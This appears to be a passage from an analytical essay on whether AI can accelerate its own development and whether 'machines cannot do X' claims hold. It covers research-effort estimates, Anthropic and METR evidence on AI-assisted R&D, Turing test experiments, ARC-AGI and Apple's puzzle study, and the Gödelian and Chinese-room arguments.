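Estimates of r are too imprecise to show which row describes AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, find that AI software also gets harder to improve, so progress would not accelerate unless AI contributed to the research. They make their own rough estimate of r by comparing two growth rates. The efficiency of AI software has been tripling each year, and so has research effort, counting both staff and computing power. Software efficiency has therefore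 doubled about once for each doubling of effort, which puts r at about 1, on the boundary. But other estimates of software progress range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times, which would put r between about 0.4 and 2.

### When computing power runs short

The worked example assumes that research needs only researchers. Thorstad objects that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time cannot be reduced, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster, however much the rest improves. He expects AI research to meet many such obstacles, since better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody will quickly make all of these thousands of times more efficient.

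Experiments are the most obvious bottleneck. AI researchers test an idea largely by training a model with it, which ties up chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. A company that multiplied its researchers by a thousand without buying more chips would have far more ideas but no more capacity to test them. If half the time on every project were spent waiting for experiments, even researchers who thought infinitely fast would only double the pace.

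But better researchers might need fewer experiments, because they could choose more promising ideas or learn more from small tests. The disagreement is about how far thinking can replace computing power, and nobody has managed to measure this. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their findings were inconclusive, as they acknowledged in a later paper with Cunningham. If thinking can replace experiments fairly easily, acceleration could continue for a long time on a fixed stock of chips. If it can't, r may start above 1 and fall below it as more experiments have to wait for chips.

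Computing power may also limit how much a new idea helps. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that advances in AI software have mainly helped the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit with an extreme formula, in which capability equals the amount of training computing power, T, multiplied by either T or the software level, A, whichever is smaller. If T is fixed at 100, better software raises capability until A reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. Further software improvements then have no effect without more chips. The formula gives a sigmoid with a known ceiling, which is what Floridi's turkey example needed. But it is only an illustration, and no one has shown that real software behaves so rigidly.

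The supply of chips is not fixed in practice. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year. Thorstad's point about physical constraints still applies, because chip factories cost billions of dollars, circuits overheat, and some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of chips would not necessarily stop AI from improving, but it could limit progress to the speed at which people build factories and data centres.

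AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research. It should do best where results are quick to check, such as whether a program runs faster, and worst at inventing new designs whose value takes months to establish. Some of the easier work also has limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in speed. In such cases Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt", an acceleration that fades as the parts AI has not sped up begin to limit overall progress.

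They also think AI progress is more likely to speed up in coding, mathematics and other easily checked work than in every field. That would matter a great deal, but it would fall short of the general superiority Good had in mind.

### Evidence from the AI companies

AI already does much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company wrote code and documents on laptops from 2021 to 2023. By 2025 and 2026, software agents were writing and editing whole files. When Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, returned from paternity leave in February 2026, some of his colleagues no longer wrote any code. In Clark (2026), *Import AI 458*, he says their jobs had become managing Claude and checking its work, and he describes an experiment in which one person ran a team of nine research agents.

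In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, and did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

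These figures are self-reported, and Claude did most of the measuring. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic itself warned about using AI to evaluate AI's work and about the lack of a standard method.

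Even if the index is accurate, it measures how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26 per cent had come to take no time and everything else had stayed the same, the research as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks would add to this, but the index doesn't show by how much.

In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had increased their productivity about fourfold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out in its review of an Anthropic risk report that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Its own survey of technical workers produced lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times, and a 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

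Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless use the fourfold figure to test whether AI progress could now sustain its own acceleration, meaning that it would speed up without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 tests. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at about 1, research effort must double each time software efficiency does, so each extra point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

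Claude's score rose by 16 points from February 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity doubled every 8 points, growing about 9 per cent per point. The feedback was therefore a little under 60 per cent as strong as it needed to be. The authors think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the feedback even weaker, but they think it is getting stronger with each generation of models.

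The conclusion is sensitive to the value of r. If AI software has improved tenfold a year rather than threefold, r is about 2.1, and research effort needs to double only once every 9 or 10 points. A fourfold gain in productivity would then be just enough. A twofold gain, at the top of the range in METR's survey, would be too small on either assumption. Self-sustaining acceleration had therefore probably not begun by mid-2026, though the data don't rule it out.

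In November 2026 METR published the results of a longer investigation inside Anthropic, for which it saw the scores of unreleased models and interviewed researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution, and saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR published its results, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

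This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, and it counts against the view that progress had already begun to level off. It also suggests that the gains shrink from one stage of research to the next. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024. Staff thought they were about four times as productive, but the models improved only about twice as fast. The three figures measure different things, and lines of code are a poor guide to useful work, but one would expect this pattern if AI had sped up programming much more than the rest of the research process. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said human code review has become a bottleneck, and Clark writes that people are often what slows the AI systems down.

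But a doubling of pace does not show that r is above 1. Anthropic's models improved while the industry was rapidly adding chips and staff, so their improvement does not show whether AI progress can sustain itself. A large new supply of AI researchers would also produce a burst of faster progress even with β at 1.3. That burst would fade as ideas got harder to find, whereas with β at 0.7 it would build. One year of faster growth is too short to distinguish the two.

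Outsiders also can hardly check METR's findings. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is hard to see in the scores of publicly released models and becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. By his account, METR found that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but expected that the pace could increase further. Readers would most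 need the redacted analysis of bottlenecks to judge that expectation.

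## What does "machines cannot do X" claim, and what became of the tasks it named?

When Sam McCandlish wrote that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, he was describing the machines of 2026. Floridi's AItheist says something much stronger in nearly the same words. Take the sentence "machines cannot write a good sonnet". A speaker could mean any of four things by it:

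| What the speaker means | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No machine could ever write a good sonnet. | One machine, at any time, that writes one |
| No machine built by present methods could write one. | A machine built by those methods that writes one |
| No machine writes good sonnets yet. | A machine that already did so when the speaker said this |
| A machine may produce a good sonnet, but without the understanding that writing one requires. | No sonnet, however good; only evidence or argument that the machine understands |

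The claim that no machine could ever do X needs an argument from principle, for instance from mathematics or from the nature of meaning. The failures of the machines built so far can't prove it, because a later machine may succeed.

The claim that present methods cannot do X is testable only if the speaker says in advance which methods count. Suppose a language model writes bad sonnets, and engineers then connect it to a separate program that checks rhyme and metre. If the speaker waits to see the new sonnets before deciding whether this is a present method or a new one, no result can prove the claim wrong.

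The claim about understanding is the hardest to test, because it allows that a machine might perform the task without understanding it. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the claim in a 1949 lecture, saying that a machine would have to write its sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that examiners already ask questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot-fashion. He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. If Jefferson accepted such an examination, a machine could in principle refute him by passing it. If he rejected it, no behaviour could refute him, and Turing thought he would then have no way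 of knowing that other people think either.

People easily shift from one of these claims to another. The "(still) cannot" that Floridi attributed to the AItheists conflates "not yet" with "never". In 2022 he cited several books with such titles, including Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do* in its 1992 edition, and David Harel's *Computers Ltd: What They Really Can't Do*. But Harel writes about problems that mathematicians have proved no program can solve, or none can solve in a reasonable time. Those limits have not moved, so Floridi's complaint about a movable target is unfair to Harel.

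### Turing's list

Turing's examples of what machines supposedly could never do include being kind, resourceful, beautiful or friendly, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

Turing thought people mostly reached such conclusions by induction. A man has seen thousands of machines. They are ugly, and each does one narrow job and is useless for a slightly different one, so he concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He traced many of the limitations to small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare, and he thought the complaint that machines lack variety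 in their behaviour was just another way of saying that they lack storage.

The diagnosis explains why people believed these things, but it doesn't show they were wrong, since a belief based on weak induction can still be true. It also applies to optimists who infer complete success from a run of successes, as Dreyfus criticised.

Turing also answered some items individually. He answered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing hardware faults from false conclusions. A machine that generalises from experience will sometimes conclude something false, even when its hardware works correctly. He also expected a machine in the imitation game to get sums wrong on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. One of his sample dialogues seems to contain an example, although he does not point it out. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the respondent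 pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

Others had said that a machine could not be the subject of its own thought. Turing answered that in the near future a machine might help to write its own programs or predict the effects of changes to its own structure. Claude's work on Anthropic's code is roughly what he described, though it came some seventy years later. Turing also thought that somebody might make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He thought it mattered, though, that a machine without such pleasures would have difficulty being friends with people in the way that people are friends with each other.

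Turing also noticed that showing how a machine could do one of these things seldom impressed the person who had called it impossible. Any method a machine uses must be mechanical, and the objector finds it "really rather base". Turing concluded that many of these objections were versions of the argument from consciousness. In the terms of the table, they were claims about understanding, though they were worded as claims about tasks.

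### Lady Lovelace and originality

The last item on the list goes back at least to Ada Lovelace's account of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark described the machines of her day. She had no evidence that a machine could originate anything, but she had not said that none ever would. Turing added that the Analytical Engine, given enough storage and speed, could have mimicked any other digital computer, so if any of them can originate something, the Engine could have too.

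He then took up two stronger versions of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work did not come from what he had been taught or from following well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He blamed the objection on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once, which would mean that nobody could learn anything by working through a calculation.

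But surprise is too weak a test, because a tossed coin can surprise people. A better test, suggested by Lovelace's own wording, is whether a machine can do something its makers do not know how to do themselves. Game-playing programs eventually passed this test.

### Chess and Go

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT. AI researchers enjoyed what they saw as the failure of his prediction, but Dreyfus protested that he had only reported what programs could do at the time, which is what his sentence literally says.

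In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½.

Go has far more possible moves at each turn than chess, and in 1997 programs still played it badly. That summer the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none.

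Floridi says AlphaGo won only because it could draw on a database of about 30 million moves and play thousands of games against itself. But its successor AlphaZero started with the rules and no human games, played against itself and became stronger than any person or earlier program. The engineers did not play well enough to tell either program which moves to make. Lovelace's sentence remains true only if telling a machine to learn counts as ordering it to perform whatever it later learns to do, and in that sense it is also true of a pupil whose teacher tells her to practise.

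These matches refuted anyone who had said that no machine could win. They counted equally against Hofstadter's assumption that a machine would need broad intelligence to win, which had made chess look like an important step towards a thinking machine. Floridi also concludes that winning doesn't require such intelligence. In his view, AlphaGo differs from a Go player as a dishwasher differs from a person washing dishes, since both get the job done but only the person understands it. This is the fourth claim in the table.

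### The aubergine and the Turing test

Floridi was willing to bet on a different task, the Turing test. In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, said that many people in AI thought a computer would be close to passing it within five years. In 2015 Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, before 16 July 2018, but none did.

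In 2022 Floridi wrote that there was still no sign of a real winner and that programs kept failing in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s. He partly blamed the judges, because some had wasted their turn on questions such as "do you like ice cream?". He compared the Turing test to a driving test, where anyone who fails is not a safe driver but someone who passes may still be unsafe. He therefore considered passing necessary but not sufficient for a form of intelligence, and called it a very low bar that no AI had cleared.

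Whether a machine has passed the Turing test depends on what Turing's criterion was. In his original game, a man and a woman answer typed questions, and the man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The numbers people usually quote come from his separate forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing.

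Early tests of large language models mostly had the judge talk to one partner and say whether it was human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that GPT-4 with its best instructions convinced judges it was human in 49.7 per cent of games, against 66 per cent for real people. GPT-3.5 managed 20 per cent, slightly less than the 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reported a later experiment in which GPT-4 reached 54 per cent but still did worse than real people. In an online version with two-minute chats, more than 1.5 million players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of those against a bot.

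Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to the three-player format. A judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges who cannot tell the two apart will pick the program as the person half the time, so a program passes if they pick it at least that often. The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran the experiment on 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Some models received only a notice that they were in a Turing test. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and its slang.

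| Program | Share of games in which judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges comparing GPT-4.5 in its persona with a real person picked the real person only 27 per cent of the time. ELIZA was included to check whether the judges were guessing, in which case they would have picked it as the human in about half of its games. Nearly a quarter of the judges who met ELIZA still took it for the human, which suggests that five minutes with a volunteer judge is not a very demanding test.

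Jones and Bergen published a peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. It reports that three systems passed as the human at least 50 per cent of the time. One of those results came from a repeat of the experiment with 15-minute conversations, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Among 205 new participants, GPT-5 passed 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, the same as LLaMa's rate in the five-minute conversations, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent.

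Turing's forecast had therefore come true by 2025, about a quarter of a century late. Even when GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were not given a persona, judges were right only 62 to 64 per cent of the time, below the 70 per cent limit in his forecast. Turing assumed a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage, whereas LLaMa's 405 billion parameters, at the usual 16 digits each, take up roughly 6,500 times as much.

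The best reason to doubt the result is that it depended on a persona. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* attributes the success to the model's "pretending to be dumber", because its instructions were to misspell words, leave out punctuation and be bad at maths. Turing would hardly have objected, since he recommended deliberate mistakes himself. Bergen's reservation is more serious. The researchers had worked out how to seem human when they wrote the persona, and he said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take.

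A Finnish experiment removed most of this help. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same game description that human players received and had it write its own instructions. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human player's. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish texts are relatively scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs much from the written language. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

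The study's small size made it easier for the model to pass. The model passed if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, and a difference is harder to detect with fewer games. The results of the 36 games are compatible with judges being right about twice as often as wrong in the long run.

When the judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author and the model used it freely. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings, or probed for known weaknesses of language models. In an earlier study by Segersven and a colleague, a model got the slang and facts of rock climbing right but could not talk convincingly to climbers about fear. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions as both players and judges, and also had mixed results.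 People sometimes took models for human, but traces of the real humans were still recognisable.

Floridi's statement that no AI had passed the Turing test was reasonable in 2022 but out of date by 2025. Ordinary judges can no longer reliably tell a well-instructed model from a human in conversations of up to 15 minutes. Nobody has shown that this holds for experts who have hours to question the model, or in every community.

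### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Critics have often said that language models repeat their training data and fail when a problem is really new. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a series of tests, ARC-AGI, to measure this. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. For the second version, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

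In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues reported that the best AI model scored 3.0 per cent on the benchmark's puzzles. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI listed a score of 95.0 per cent for its own model, GPT-6 Astra, in a table it compiled itself. Developers can train models on the public sample puzzles, so the score reflects practice with this type of puzzle as well as a general ability to handle new ones. But memorised answers can't explain a high score on puzzles that the designers kept secret. Anyone who said in 2025 that models built on the methods of the time could not do such puzzles now has to argue that Astra's methods are different.

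Another much-discussed claim came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models that write out many intermediate steps before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers made each puzzle harder by enlarging it. The models coped with small and medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write fewer steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

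Part of this collapse may come from small errors compounding over many moves, rather than from a limit on what the models can do. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will finish the 8-disk puzzle without an error in 77 per cent of attempts, the 10-disk puzzle in 36 per cent and the 12-disk puzzle in less than 2 per cent. A person working by hand would show a similar collapse. Compounding errors do not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which remains the study's most interesting finding.

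Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, naming the model Claude Opus as his co-author. He later called it a joke, but one of its objections was sound. Another of Apple's puzzles requires pairs of people to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, and Apple's researchers had marked the models down for not finding one. Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that the models did well when he asked for a program that would print the moves.

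Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles, with mixed results. Models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, and the limit on how much text they could produce did not fully explain this. Later that year Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave language models one move at a time and took votes among several answers, so that one wrong answer would not ruin the solution.

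So Apple's result was largely right about what a single model could do in one long answer in 2025, at least for the Tower of Hanoi, but it did not show that language models cannot carry out long procedures. A sceptic could object that Meyerson's team deserves the credit because it supplied the strategy and the voting. That is a fair objection to the claim that a model can organise the work by itself, but machines built by present methods can still do the task.

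### When is it fair to change X?

After each of these successes, somebody said that the test had never been the right one. Defenders of AI call this moving the goalposts. Whether it is unfair depends on which of the four claims the speaker made. Someone who says only that machines do not yet do X can reasonably choose a new X whenever a machine succeeds. The change is evasive if the speaker had offered the old X as evidence of what machines could never do, and still says "never" with the same confidence after a machine has done it.

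There can be good reasons for changing the test. Tests made for people rely on certain abilities going together. Someone who can hold an intelligent conversation for five minutes can usually also plan a journey and learn a new job, so an employer can learn a good deal from the conversation. A machine may have one ability without the others, as Deep Blue did. Bergen now says that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since judges went by spelling, tone and small talk. His correction is reasonable because he based it on how judges decided. Segersven and Henttonen think that critics who speak of surface mimicry underrate the test, since passing as a member of a community takes a great deal of knowledge about it.

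Bad test items are another good reason, and so are leaked ones. If questions and answers are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop, so leaks do not explain the progress of the best systems. Sceptics who exclude leaked questions should also exclude Apple's impossible river-crossing puzzles, which made the models look worse than they were.

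It also helps to ask whether the speaker stated the new condition before or after the machine succeeded. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Jones and Bergen's study, one contributor did not want to say that AI had passed until it had done so under further conditions. It is reasonable to ask for a harder test, such as longer sessions with expert judges, but people should be able to pass it, and the person asking should say what they will concede if a machine passes it too.

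Floridi said before the models passed the Turing test that passing it was not sufficient for intelligence, so he would not be changing his standard by repeating it now. But in 2022 he also called the test a way to check whether AI is getting any closer, and cited the steady failures against people who expected true AI. If failing the test made true AI less likely, passing it must make true AI more likely, though perhaps only slightly, especially since he considered the test such a low bar.

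Machines still fail at plenty of tasks, and a sceptic can always name another, but these failures are evidence only that machines cannot do the tasks yet. A sceptic who claims they never will has to explain how the new task differs from chess, Go and Chollet's puzzles, which machines also failed at before succeeding. Some items on Turing's list do differ, because nobody can say what score would settle whether a machine enjoys strawberries or has fallen in love.

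## Do the arguments from principle show a limit on machines?

A sceptic who says that machines will never do something needs an argument from principle, and philosophers, logicians and biologists have produced several. If they worked, some would show that machines can't perform a particular task. Others would show only that a machine doesn't understand what it is doing, which wouldn't rule out Good's ultraintelligent machine.

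### Gödel's theorem

The most precise of these arguments comes from mathematical logic. A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving statements from them. The system is consistent if its rules never allow a proof of both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that covers simple arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". Gödel encoded statements and proofs as numbers, so this statement takes the form of an ordinary but very long claim about whole numbers.

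If the system proved this statement, it could also prove that the statement has a proof, because checking a proof is only arithmetic once numbers stand for statements. But the statement says it has no proof, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove the statement, and since that is what the statement says, the statement is true.

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument about machines:

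1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so a formal system can represent everything it could ever assert.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true statement, its Gödel sentence, that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this statement is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Engineers could add the missing statement to the machine's axioms, but that would make a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas also considers a machine that adds Gödel sentences to itself forever. Its additions still follow a finite rule, and anyone who knows the rule can construct another sentence that the machine cannot prove.

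Turing had answered an argument of this kind eleven years earlier. He preferred to state it using his own result that every digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, will give a wrong answer or none to certain questions about what other machines will do. He replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that a person who outdoes one machine on a question has not outdone all machines, since another might answer it correctly.

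Lucas had a fair answer to the remark about other machines. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a particular machine as a model of the mind and Lucas then finds something it can't do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes a later description in which he calls the argument a "schema for constructing a disproof" rather than a single conclusive proof. But this doesn't answer Turing's main reply, because Lucas still has to show that he would win every round.

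He would win only if he could tell that the machine was consistent. Gödel's proof shows that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. It cannot prove the Gödel sentence itself only because, by Gödel's second theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency. People have no general method for finding out whether a machine is consistent. Nobody could read all 405 billion of LLaMa's parameters, let alone see that a program containing them would never contradict itself.

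Lucas tries to get round this by using his opponent's own claim that the machine is equivalent to a human mind. If it is, then it is consistent provided that we are. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas replies that anything can be proved in an inconsistent system, whereas people don't assert just anything. He says they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, so their inconsistencies are mistakes rather than a policy. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

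That is a good reason to make the assumption, but it doesn't amount to knowing that the assumption is true. Lucas mentions naive set theory, which seemed to be common sense until logicians found a contradiction in it. And if people count as consistent because they correct their mistakes, a machine that corrects its mistakes should count as consistent too. Lucas says that Gödel's theorem would still apply to such a machine. But the version he uses requires a rule that lists everything the machine asserts, and a machine that retracts assertions might not have one.

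No machine can correctly answer every question about whether a given program will ever stop if its first answer has to be final. But a machine that can revise its answer will always end up with the right one if it first answers "no", then runs the program and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. We can't always tell, however, whether a "no" is final. Logicians can extend Gödel's theorem to machines like this, but only by assuming that all the machine's final answers are true, which is even harder to know than that the machine is consistent.

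Gödel was more careful than Lucas. He claimed only that either no machine can match the mathematical output of an idealised human mind, or there are mathematical truths that even such a mind cannot prove. He believed the first but did not think he could show it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, states explicit principles about proof and truth from which Gödel's either-or claim follows rigorously. Earlier results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that these principles do not yield the stronger conclusion Lucas wanted. Koellner thinks these principles cover everything that Lucas's side has assumed, and he concludes that Lucas's argument rests on an oversight, as does the version that the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose published in 1989.

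Penrose tried again in 1994. Roughly, he supposes that he is a certain machine and derives a contradiction from what he would then know about himself. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, objects that the reasoning seems to use an unrestricted notion of truth, which applies even to statements about truth. Such a notion leads to paradoxes like "this statement is false", so Penrose's premises would contradict each other even without any claim about machines. In his 2018 sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner agrees that the argument needs a notion of truth of this general kind, and constructs a system in which to test the argument.

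If Lucas were right, there would be something that each machine cannot do, so his conclusion is about performance. But the limit is tiny. He grants that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect, and he calls the question they cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". Neither an engineer nor a machine would need to assert Gödel sentences to design a better chip. Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complex artefact might "begin to have a mind of its own" and answer his question correctly, though he says it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. This makes "no machine can" true by definition, which wouldn't reassure someone who is worried about the artefact.

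### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. His example is a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A program like Schank's could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, though the story never says so.

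Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to the ones that come in, identifying each character only by its shape. The people outside call the incoming batches a script, a story and some questions, and call what he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. His answers look equally good from outside in both languages, but he understands only the English. Searle concludes that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese by running these rules as a program either, because he has everything that the program could give it.

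The thought experiment supports a short general argument. A program consists of rules about the form of symbols, whereas a mind has thoughts about things such as hamburgers. Form alone cannot give a symbol meaning, so running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

Searle's argument also applies to large language models, even though nobody wrote rules for them the way Schank wrote rules for restaurants. A trained model produces text by arithmetic that a person could in principle do by hand. LLaMa needs roughly 800 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word, which would take the man in the room more than 25,000 years at one per second.

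The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and the paper, does understand it. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, so if he didn't understand Chinese, the system couldn't either.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked this answer in a 1982 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. A person can enjoy a pizza, Dennett wrote, but it is pointless to look for the part of the person that enjoys it. A whole can have properties that none of its parts have. He also complained that Searle made the system sound trivial by describing it as a man with "bits of paper", when a fairer picture would be a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. The 25,000 years support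 him here. People have no experience of a system like that, so their feeling that it obviously couldn't understand is weak evidence.

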